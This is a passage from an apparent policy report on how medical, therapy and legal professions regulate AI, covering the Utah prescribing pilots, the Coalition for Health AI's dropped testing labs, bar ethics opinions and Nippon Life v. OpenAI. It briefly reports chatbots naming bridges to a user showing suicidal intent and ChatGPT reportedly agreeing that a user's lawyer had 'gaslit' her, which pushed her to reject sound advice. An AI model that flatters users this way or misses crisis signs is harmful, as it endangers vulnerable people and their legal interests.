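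This arrangement gives a physician a role but doesn't require one to direct each patient's treatment. It probably fails the AMA's first condition after the first 100 patients, although it comes close to the association's idea of earning authority through evidence. The short list limits the damage from a mistake, and the staged review lets the state stop the pilot early.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replies that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, expects AI that makes decisions without a human to break down the relationship between patient and physician. In Utah's case, that argument is stronger when a renewal would have given a physician a chance to notice a new symptom or a drug that no longer helps, and weaker when the patient has no regular doctor or would run out of medicine while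 waiting for an appointment.

Physicians can also argue that the trials are too small to reliably reveal rare harms. Suppose an AI system makes an error that seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance that it harms none of the first 500 patients this way is 0.999 to the 500th power, or about 61 percent. Nolla's system could therefore complete both stages of close review with a clean record and still be too dangerous for a mild complaint such as acne. The errors would then have to show up in the weekly samples. Utah can answer this argument by collecting reports of harm from patients and pharmacies for as long as the system runs, and by comparing them with the results of ordinary prescribing, which also harms some patients.

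### Therapists and the limits on AI therapy

Illinois therapists got roughly what Texas physicians had wanted from the AMA. In August 2025 the state enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Representative Bob Morgan had introduced the bill, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers had supported it. Under the act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan that AI produces. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

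The law lets therapists use AI for administrative work, including scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it to help with a recorded session. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The ban protects therapists' title and paid work more completely than it protects people in distress. A company that advertises an AI therapist must leave the state or find licensed professionals to provide the service, but the law probably does not cover a general chatbot that people confide in, as long as nobody markets it as therapy.

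Patients have reason to want some protection. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) found that chatbots sometimes missed signs of suicidal intent. In one test, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and chatbots named them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) had a more encouraging result. It assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to either a purpose-built chatbot or a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, considerably more than on the waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is better evidence for supervised AI therapy than for an unsupervised product. Illinois now prohibits both unless a licensed professional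 conducts the therapy.

In 2025, Nevada barred companies from offering AI that they present as able to provide mental healthcare, and largely restricted therapists' use of AI to administrative tasks. Utah allowed mental health chatbots that year but required them to disclose that they are not human, and it limited advertising and the sale of users' data. The American Psychological Association focused on deception, and in early 2025 it warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AMA asked federal lawmakers in April 2026 for stronger safeguards on mental health chatbots.

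A rule against deception places little burden on an honest company, and it covers products that involve no therapist. The Illinois rule requires a licensed person for every client, in a field where many people already struggle to find or afford one. People who can pay for a therapist lose little, but those who cannot may turn to a general chatbot, which was not designed for therapy and which the state's new law was not written to supervise.

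## The Coalition for Health AI and its plan for testing laboratories

The AMA wants auditable evidence that autonomous medical AI is safe, but its June 2026 resolution leaves open who should check that evidence. Two years earlier, the Coalition for Health AI had proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI for healthcare, and senior federal officials had backed the idea. The coalition dropped the laboratories in 2025. This is the clearest case so far of a private body trying and failing to become part of the regulatory system for AI.

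### Founders, money and federal observers

Brian Anderson, a former family physician, helped found the coalition in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. The coalition became a non-profit in March 2024, with Anderson as chief executive. *Amazon, CVS, Google, Mayo Clinic, Stanford Others Join Coalition for Health AI* (Pennic, 2024) names five of the founding partners in its headline. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* adds Microsoft, UnitedHealth and the hospital group Mass General Brigham. A few of these organisations both sell and buy AI.

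Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some young companies share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public, but if the coalition earns more when a company sells more, it has a reason to judge that company's product favorably.

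Two federal officials sat on the board without a vote. Healthcare Dive identifies them as Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both were among the nine people who wrote the original proposal, as was Anderson. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) argued that the country had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively, and called for a public-private partnership to support the laboratories. Unlike the NAIC's commissioners, Tripathi and Tazbaz had helped write the private proposal they might later have to judge.

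Tripathi and the FDA's representative left the coalition's board in July 2024. Tripathi said he resigned after becoming the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to take part at that level. Gizmodo reports that the two cited conflicts of interest.

### From a vendor's model to a public report card

Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open in 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared them to the private laboratories whose stickers certify electrical appliances, and their results to the car safety ratings in *Consumer Reports*. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* said the laboratories would be at Duke, Mayo, Stanford and other member institutions.

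Suppose a company sells software that predicts which heart failure patients will soon need hospital care. Under the plan, the company would submit the model to a laboratory, which would run it on patient data and measure its accuracy overall and for different groups of patients. The laboratory would also simulate the software's use in a hospital, study whether clinicians could work with it, and monitor it after hospitals installed it. The results would appear in a public registry. A large hospital could compare report cards before buying and then run its own tests, while a rural clinic without data scientists could rely on the laboratory.

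The coalition planned to certify laboratories that would evaluate the software. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* said the coalition would hold the laboratories to ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, partly to keep them free of commercial conflicts of interest.

In October 2024, about 80 people from the coalition's member organisations met in Las Vegas. They were still asking who the laboratories' main customers were, who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

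The first certified testing service opened in late spring 2025. By then, the coalition had stopped using the word "laboratory". The software company BeeKeeperAI ran the service with patient data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The service described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* differed from the plan in several ways.

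| | The coalition's plan | BeeKeeperAI's service (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Accuracy, bias, usability and monitoring, for many kinds of AI | Performance of heart failure models on a prepared data set, with other uses to follow |
| Who pays | Undecided | The developer, at a price that depends on the data, the time and the model's complexity |
| Results | Public | The vendor decides whether to publish |
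| Conflicts of interest | Laboratories free of commercial conflicts | Disclosures and agreements; Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI |

The change to the third row matters most to hospitals. A vendor that can hide a bad result loses only the fee, so the registry would fill up with good results. Hospitals would then have trouble telling a weak product from an untested one.

### The health department's plan of January 2025

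Federal officials were interested partly because the FDA was short of staff and money, and partly because it has no authority over many AI tools. Software that predicts missed appointments or helps an insurer decide on prior authorization may not meet the legal definition of a medical device. If it doesn't, it can reach hospitals and insurers without any regulatory review, as the Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged in its strategic plan for AI (HHS, 2025). In September 2024 the department's deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson said he did not know what her announcement meant.

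The department published the strategic plan in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. In it, the department anticipated that public and private bodies would have to share the work of checking health AI, and raised the possibility of new rules to support this. A footnote to that passage cites the article by Shah and colleagues. The department also said it would explore ways to encourage hospitals and insurers to undergo outside audits by certified bodies without conflicts of interest.

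This was the closest the laboratories came to public authority. The plan created no rule, and its proposal on audits did not name the coalition or anyone else as the auditor. It mentioned the coalition in a list of industry efforts, for its model card, a more modest product that summarises how a developer built and tested an AI model.

The model card had a firmer legal footing than the laboratories. A federal rule already required certain electronic health record software to give users information about the AI it contains, and the coalition had matched its template to that rule. Working groups of vendors and hospitals agreed on the minimum a card should disclose. The card describes training data in general terms, so vendors do not have to reveal trade secrets. Anderson told Gizmodo that the doctor and the health system, not the vendor, are ultimately liable when a model is used. The hospital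 therefore carries most of the risk if the card's summary of the evidence leaves out something important.

### Capture, cartels and the coalition's reply

Republicans in Congress criticised the laboratories from the start. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that they did not "pass the smell test" and showed signs of attempted regulatory capture. Jeff Shuren, who led the FDA's medical device centre, replied that the agency might consider anything useful the coalition produced, but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them". However, an FDA official sat on the coalition's board, which is hard to reconcile with his answer.

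In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to support its objectives but warn it against outsourcing its work to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. Later that year, Miller-Meeks and three House colleagues asked Tripathi to withdraw support for the laboratories, which they said would "lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation", according to Fox in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

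Venture investors made a similar case. Julie Yoo, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that big corporations wanted to "seize the market under the guise of safety", and that extra reviews of startups' intellectual property were slowing innovation. Her firm invests in health startups, so it also had money at stake. Still, outsiders had reason to worry about the plan, because a startup might have had to submit its model to a laboratory at a hospital system that was developing AI itself or had invested in a rival.

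Under President Trump, the department's leaders adopted this objection. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, told Politico that the coalition could become a "cartel" that startups felt they had to join, and said "they don't speak for us", according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. In October 2025 he and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, published *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* in the Washington Examiner. They called the coalition "a virtual and unethical syndicate", compared its role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety, and promised not to make taxpayers fund its laboratories. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the article on 8 October and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

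O'Neill and Makary were wrong to write that the Biden administration had given the coalition the power to regulate startups. O'Neill had told Politico that the coalition had no regulatory authority. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit competition, and the officials' public statements described the risk of such an agreement more than an actual one. Their argument about incentives was better, because companies that sell AI should not control the tests their competitors need to pass.

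Anderson told members that the coalition had "no regulatory mission or role", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. He called its standards voluntary and said that 700 of its 3,000 members were startups, which joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy. Each company, whatever its size, had one seat in a working group.

These figures are good evidence against the charge that the coalition excluded startups. They are weaker evidence against the charge that large firms controlled it, because the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors. Testing was voluntary, but if the plan had worked and most hospitals had come to expect a report card, a vendor without one would have struggled to sell. Small vendors would have found the fee harder to afford.

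### Why the laboratories failed

The plan for laboratories ended before the October attack. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the beginning of Trump's second term, in early 2025. He gave that account later, though, and on 3 June 2025 he was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead". By then, the coalition had announced their replacement, a group of "assurance resource providers". Apart from BeeKeeperAI, these were companies such as Signal1 that help hospitals monitor AI they already use. Even if the change is dated to June, it came four months before Kennedy's post.

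Anderson attributes it to cost and demand. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He said the coalition had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tests before a purchase, but they cared more about monitoring afterwards.

BeeKeeperAI's experience supports his view of demand. It opened with no models under test and none lined up. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, explained that many startups are less ready than they say, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves". Hospitals had little reason to insist on the testing. The department's plan warned that even AI tools with regulatory clearance may do worse in a new clinical setting, and BeeKeeperAI could not test a model on a particular hospital's patients, so a careful buyer would have had to repeat the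 work.

Conflicts of interest made it hard to decide who should run the laboratories. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* said that letting every hospital run its own would disadvantage small hospitals, and that letting large AI developers run them would be ethically worse. Academic medical centres had the data and the expertise, but they also had investments and AI projects of their own.

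Politics probably mattered well before October. The 2024 election removed the officials who had talked about supporting the laboratories with federal rules, and the critics' party took over the department. Anderson says his early meetings with the new administration went well, which is evidence against direct pressure from it, though he also has reason to present the change as a response to his members. The most likely explanation is that too few vendors and hospitals would pay for testing voluntarily, and after the election the government was unlikely to require or fund it.

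Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the administration's criticism, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his board seat. Neither company publicly linked its decision to the administration. Anderson says no hospital or other healthcare provider left. In February 2026 the coalition told its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified, and turned the scheme into a broader partner programme.

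Others have taken up the original idea. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller laboratory for AI that predicts cardiovascular disease. A Nordic proposal, *Misaligned by design*, borrows the American laboratories' tests but would give the work to national medicines agencies, research networks and the bodies that certify medical devices in the EU. This would keep competitors from judging one another.

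### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The coalition's other route to influence was a partnership with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, announced in June 2025. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring good practice on AI to more than 80 percent of the country's healthcare organisations. The two published their first guidance on 17 September. It recommends that hospitals adopt AI policies, test tools locally and monitor them, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). The non-binding guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events.

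In May 2026 the coalition followed it with playbooks on how to set up an oversight committee, assess risks and supervise vendors. The Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, in early June. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* notes that a hospital does not need Joint Commission accreditation to apply. Applicants must show that they manage data well, reduce risk and bias, monitor their tools and train their staff.

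The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products. Hospitals have to show that they manage their AI products responsibly, but vendors do not have to pass a test showing that the products work, which the laboratory plan would have required. The NAIC's 2023 edits on vendor contracts had a similar effect.

In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification. It had spent years refining its AI governance, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, so the certificate mostly recognises work it had already done. Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that they had designed the programme for small rural clinics too.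 Whether it works for small clinics won't be clear until some have completed it.

Accreditation could make these standards hard for hospitals to refuse. Hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay them, and federal law lets them satisfy most of those conditions by earning accreditation from an approved private body. The Joint Commission is the largest such body. A hospital may choose another accreditor or a state inspection instead, but few can do without Medicare's money, and changing accreditors is inconvenient. If the Joint Commission moved parts of its AI certification into its ordinary accreditation standards, thousands of hospitals would have to comply or leave the Joint Commission, even though no legislature had passed a law on AI.

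Hospitals could also face growing pressure while the certification remains separate. A malpractice insurer might ask for the certificate before offering a discount, and an injured patient's lawyer might cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does, an effect Streeck and Schmitter described.

O'Neill and Makary promised that no non-profit would act as an implicitly government-backed regulator, but the Joint Commission has long done something close to that. The important difference from the laboratories is that the Joint Commission's role has a basis in law. Congress authorised the use of private accreditors, and the agency that runs Medicare approves them and can withdraw its approval. The coalition relied on a footnote in a strategic plan, which the next administration could ignore.

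Since then the coalition has concentrated on practical guidance. In August 2026 it set up a group to help healthcare organisations defend against the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and use those same models (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). By December, Anderson was arguing that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work. He discussed whether state sandboxes, which are supervised trials like Utah's prescribing pilots, could provide that proof (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The Joint Commission's certification cannot, because a hospital can be certified without anyone having tested the products it uses.

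## Law: bar associations apply existing professional rules to AI

American lawyers already had binding rules on competence, confidentiality, honesty and fees when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bar associations therefore had less need for new laws or certificates than physicians' associations did, and they mostly published opinions on what the existing rules require of lawyers who use AI.

States also restrict who may practise law, and courts and legislatures are now considering whether those restrictions apply to chatbots. The profession has an interest in defending the restrictions, because lawyers' incomes depend more on the outcome than on any guidance about how they use software.

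### Who makes rules for American lawyers

The American Bar Association, which lawyers join voluntarily, writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers in a state only once its highest court adopts them, often with changes, and that court also decides on later amendments. In April 2026, for example, the California Supreme Court ruled on two petitions from the State Bar to change the state's rules, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Amends Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026).

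State bars interpret the rules and often help to enforce them. More than half the states, including Alabama and California, require practising lawyers to join the state bar, which in those states is an arm of the state. The State Bar of California issues guidance, but it also licenses lawyers, investigates complaints against them and can bring charges. The New York State Bar Association is voluntary and can only persuade lawyers to follow its guidance, because New York's courts admit and discipline lawyers themselves.

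Opinions from a bar's ethics committee are usually advisory. In Georgia, an opinion on any subject becomes binding once the state's Supreme Court approves it, according to the State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026).

### The duties in Formal Opinion 512

On 29 July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The opinion explains how existing professional rules apply to these tools and adds no new ones.

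To be competent, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, but need not become an expert. How much checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants AI to summarise hundreds of contracts may test it on a smaller set by comparing the summaries with the documents, and then rely on it for the rest. The committee also thought that tools designed for legal work might need less checking, especially if the lawyer had used them successfully before.

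That last suggestion was risky. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI research tools from the two main legal publishers and found that they hallucinated, giving false or wrongly sourced answers, 17 to 33 percent of the time. The products have changed since, but in 2024 a lawyer had little reason to trust a tool just because it was sold to lawyers.

The duty of confidentiality covers all information about a client's case, even information that is not secret. Some AI tools learn from what users type and might reveal one client's information in an answer to somebody else. Before entering client information into such a tool, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent, which includes explaining this risk. A standard clause in the client's initial contract is not enough.

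Lawyers do not have to tell clients about every use of AI. They must answer honestly if a client asks, and must raise the subject themselves if they need consent, if AI affects the fee, or if its output will influence an important decision, such as whether to settle.

Lawyers' most visible failures with AI have been breaches of their duty of candour to courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to check citations and legal analysis before filing, and to correct any false statement they have already made. The problem has grown anyway, and by July 2026 one researcher had documented 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations, according to *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

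The duty of supervision requires partners and managers to set a policy on AI and train lawyers and staff to follow it. They must also look into a vendor's security and data handling, much as they would for any outside contractor.

### A ten-hour task that now takes two

The fee rule costs lawyers the most. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour used to spend ten hours drafting a type of motion, so the client paid $3,000. With AI, the lawyer spends two hours writing instructions, checking the draft and rewriting its weak parts. Under Opinion 512, the lawyer may bill only for those two hours, or $600, so the client saves $2,400.

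If the vendor charges $40 to process this particular motion, the lawyer can generally pass on that cost without a markup, for a total of $640. A monthly subscription to a general drafting tool is overhead, like rent. The lawyer also cannot bill a client for time spent learning a tool for general use, though a client who insists on a particular tool can agree to pay for the time spent learning it.

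Flat fees are harder to judge. A lawyer who had always charged a flat $3,000 for the motion would now earn $1,500 an hour for two hours of work. The committee warned that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. It gave no formula, so a lawyer who cut the fee to $1,500, splitting the saving with the client, could not tell from the opinion whether that was low enough.

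An article in LLRX, an online journal on law and technology, welcomed much of the opinion but said it "misfires" on fees. A good argument for that view is that a client who agrees to a flat fee buys a result, and gets the same motion whether it takes two hours or ten. Lawyers who must pass most of the savings from AI on to clients also have less reason to invest in it or to offer flat fees, which help people of modest means to budget. On the other hand, clients rarely know how long legal work takes, so competition may be slow to lower prices.

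The rule is hard to explain as self-interest, because association members who follow it send smaller bills. Its practical effect may be limited, since a client billed for ten hours cannot easily discover that the work took two, and the opinion does not stop lawyers from raising their hourly rates.

### From state to state

California's State Bar issued guidance in November 2023, before the American Bar Association (ABA) did, and the Daily Journal's *Generative AI in Legal Practice* describes it as the first from any lawyer regulator. A working group that included outside experts had watched product demonstrations and surveyed every licensed lawyer in the state. Florida, New Jersey and Pennsylvania followed in the first half of 2024. The ABA's Opinion 512 cites some of these state opinions and covers largely the same duties, so it mostly gathered an existing consensus.

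Other states could then reuse the reasoning because most have rules based on the same model. An unofficial guide, Litigator Tracker's *AI Professional Ethics*, says that Mississippi adopted Opinion 512 word for word. Alaska's bar reached similar conclusions in April 2025, according to a list kept by Internet For Lawyers (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) relies on Opinion 512 throughout but adds advice on agents. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced the 2023 version in May. It also covers agents, but it cites California's rules and statutes rather than Opinion 512.

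| Subject | Opinion 512 (2024) | California (2026) | Alabama (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking output | Depends on the tool and task; a tested sample may be enough | Lawyers review and approve all outputs, decisions, advice and filings | Lawyers verify every citation and review every draft in substance |
| Client information | Informed consent for tools that learn from it | Informed consent if the tool may pose a material risk | Remove names where possible, prefer business versions of tools, and get consent if risk remains |
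| Agents | No separate advice | No filing, legal advice or substantive legal decision without meaningful supervision | A documented human check before any action |
| Flat fees | The old fee may be unreasonable | Lawyers may build time savings into competitive rates | No specific advice |

Alabama and California agree with the American Bar Association on hourly billing. In Alabama's example, AI takes ten minutes to write a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours. The lawyer may bill for reviewing and correcting the brief, but not for the four hours. California is more relaxed about flat fees and suggests them for predictable work.

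Alabama's guidance describes an agent that notices a new case file, drafts a response, emails it to the client, enters the deadline in a calendar and updates the firm's records. Read literally, a human check "before any action" would require a lawyer to approve the calendar entry as well as the email, which removes much of the reason to use an agent. California's approach is more workable. It calls for more oversight as a system gains autonomy, and forbids lawyers to let AI file documents or communicate with a court by itself.

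In February 2026, Oregon's bar addressed a narrower use: whether firms may let AI agents talk to prospective clients. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the bar's answer was "Yes, qualified." In May, Virginia's bar asked for comments on whether a lawyer must tell the court about AI errors in an opponent's filing, and when to report the opponent for discipline (Virginia State Bar, *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902*, 2026).

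Voluntary bar associations have also addressed AI. On 31 October, delegates approved the New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. This would give state courts a text to adopt, which an ethics opinion does not.

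### From guidance to binding law

Few court rules or statutes copy Opinion 512. Many judges have issued orders on AI in court filings, but the first came in 2023, before the opinion existed. Some of these orders require lawyers to disclose that they used AI or certify that they checked its output.

California has moved furthest towards putting bar guidance into its rules. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider adding the principles of the bar's 2023 guidance to the official comments on the rules, and to address AI agents. The State Bar's ethics committee proposed changes to six rules in March 2026. According to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), the changes would write specific AI obligations into the rules for the first time. In California, however, comments only help to interpret a rule,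 and the State Bar cannot discipline a lawyer for breaching a comment alone.

The State Bar of California softened three proposals after the first round of public comments. The March version of its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output. The June version instead required them to exercise professional judgment about their use of AI, and kept an explicit duty to verify only for legal authorities they cite. It also replaced a duty to inform clients when AI significantly affects a case with a duty to evaluate what clients need to know, and changed "material risk" to "substantial risk" in the comment on confidentiality. The State Bar attributed the changes to public comments but did not say whose. The California Supreme Court makes the final decision on the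 amendments.

The California legislature acted faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* called it the country's first law of its kind, while Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, placed California among the first states with such a law. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to verify its output and correct errors.

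These duties resemble Opinion 512, but their wording closely follows a standard for judges who use AI, down to the phrase "erroneous or hallucinated output". California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, had written that standard. Senator Thomas Umberg sponsored the bill himself, and the legislative analysis lists no bar association among its supporters or opponents. A privacy group, a labour union and a technology advocacy group supported the bill. The American Arbitration Association, which had introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, opposed it.

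SB 574 is stricter than the bar guidance in two ways. Lawyers must disclose the use of generative AI for every document they submit to a court, whereas the State Bar only told them to check whether the court required disclosure. They also may not put confidential information into a system that unauthorised people can access, even if the client consents. This protects witnesses and opponents, who have no say in the client's decision. The law is weaker than the late June version of the bill in one respect, because legislators later removed duties to avoid unlawful discrimination and delete biased content.

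SB 574 lets the State Bar approve an outside organisation to handle complaints about certified arbitrators and mediators, but bars any "voluntary association of attorneys" from the job. The legislative analysis gives potential bias as the reason.

### Quicken Family Lawyer

Rules on unauthorised practice were once much looser. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Illinois courts were already rejecting documents from unlicensed representatives, to protect litigants from "pretenders". By the late 1800s, corporations were competing with lawyers for paperwork outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

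In the 1990s, Texas applied its ban on the unauthorised practice of law to software. Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including wills, leases and employment contracts. The program asked customers questions, suggested documents and filled them in. The Texas Supreme Court had appointed a committee, made up mostly of lawyers, to enforce the ban, and the committee sued the company.

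In January 1999, a federal judge ruled for the committee and banned sales of the program in Texas. He reasoned that the program did more than a printed book of forms, because it chose and customised documents and gave customers a false sense that they could rely on the documents. He rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the program as speech.

Within months, the Texas legislature excluded books, forms, software and similar products from the practice of law, provided they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban. The exemption might cover a chatbot that carries this notice, though legislators in 1999 were thinking of fixed questionnaires, and a chatbot can advise on facts that its makers never anticipated.

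### Chatbots in court and in the New York Senate

The main test so far is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which was pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer told her she could not, she uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT replied that he had, and she fired her lawyers. She then filed two lawsuits and more than 60 documents that Nippon says ChatGPT wrote, including one with an invented citation.

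Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a product can draft a useful brief without intending anything, although Kalish thinks they conflict. He is more persuasive when he points out that Nippon sued under a statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which seems to fit better.

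New York's legislature considered a more direct rule, Senate Bill S7263, which would let people sue for damages when a chatbot gives a "substantive" response that would amount to unlicensed professional practice if a person gave it. A company could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot, whereas in Texas a clear notice takes software outside the definition of legal practice. The New York bill covers businesses that own, operate or deploy the chatbot, but not developers that only license the underlying technology to them (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

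The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (January 2026), which does not represent the views of the whole association. The committee thought the bill covered too many occupations, including interior design and land surveying, and urged legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk. It also proposed broadening the definition of "chatbot" to include systems controlled through images or gestures, and making the rule on the size of warning notices more practical.

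The later text, published with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), shows little of this influence. Its sponsors kept the narrower definition of a chatbot and a long list of professions, including optometry, engineering and architecture. They removed a list of exempt software that the committee had called unnecessary, but replaced the whole definition with one from another statute.

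The Consumer Technology Association, a trade association for more than 1,200 technology companies, opposed the bill because it could stop chatbots from giving basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits (Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*). The Senate sent the bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and it remained there, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). LexisNexis (2026) reported in January that a Missouri bill, SB 1395, also addressed AI and the unauthorised practice of law.

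### Protection from bad advice and access to any advice

People who rely on bad legal advice can lose a home, a claim or custody of a child, and often discover the mistake after the deadline for fixing it. A lawyer has passed an exam, owes duties to the client, and can be sued or disbarred. A chatbot offers none of these protections, and its tendency to agree with users is dangerous when they need to be told no. If Nippon's account is accurate, a lawyer had given Dela Torre correct advice, and ChatGPT helped persuade her to reject it. Her opponent also had to pay lawyers to answer dozens of filings.

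The sponsors of the New York bill want only licensed humans to give professional advice, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Critics see this aim as protectionism, an objection Nicastro (2026) makes in the title of *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*. Another critic, in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), accepts that a chatbot should not invent a bar number, but argues that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and legal practice begins.

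The access-to-justice argument is that banning AI legal help would not give lawyers to people who have none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help or inadequate help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For a tenant facing eviction, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be filling out a court form alone. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves.

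A chatbot that explains an eviction notice and lists the filing deadline carries a modest risk and can help someone who would otherwise do nothing. One that urges a person to fire their lawyer and reopen a settled case needs stronger safeguards. A law aimed at deception and harmful errors would distinguish between these cases better than one based on whether the answer was "substantive".

Regulators can already act against deception. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. Under an order that became final in early 2025, the company paid $193,000 and must have evidence before claiming that its service performs as well as a lawyer. Utah's Supreme Court took a different approach in 2020 and began letting approved providers from outside the traditional profession offer legal services while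 it monitored complaints.

### The dentists' case and its lesson for bars

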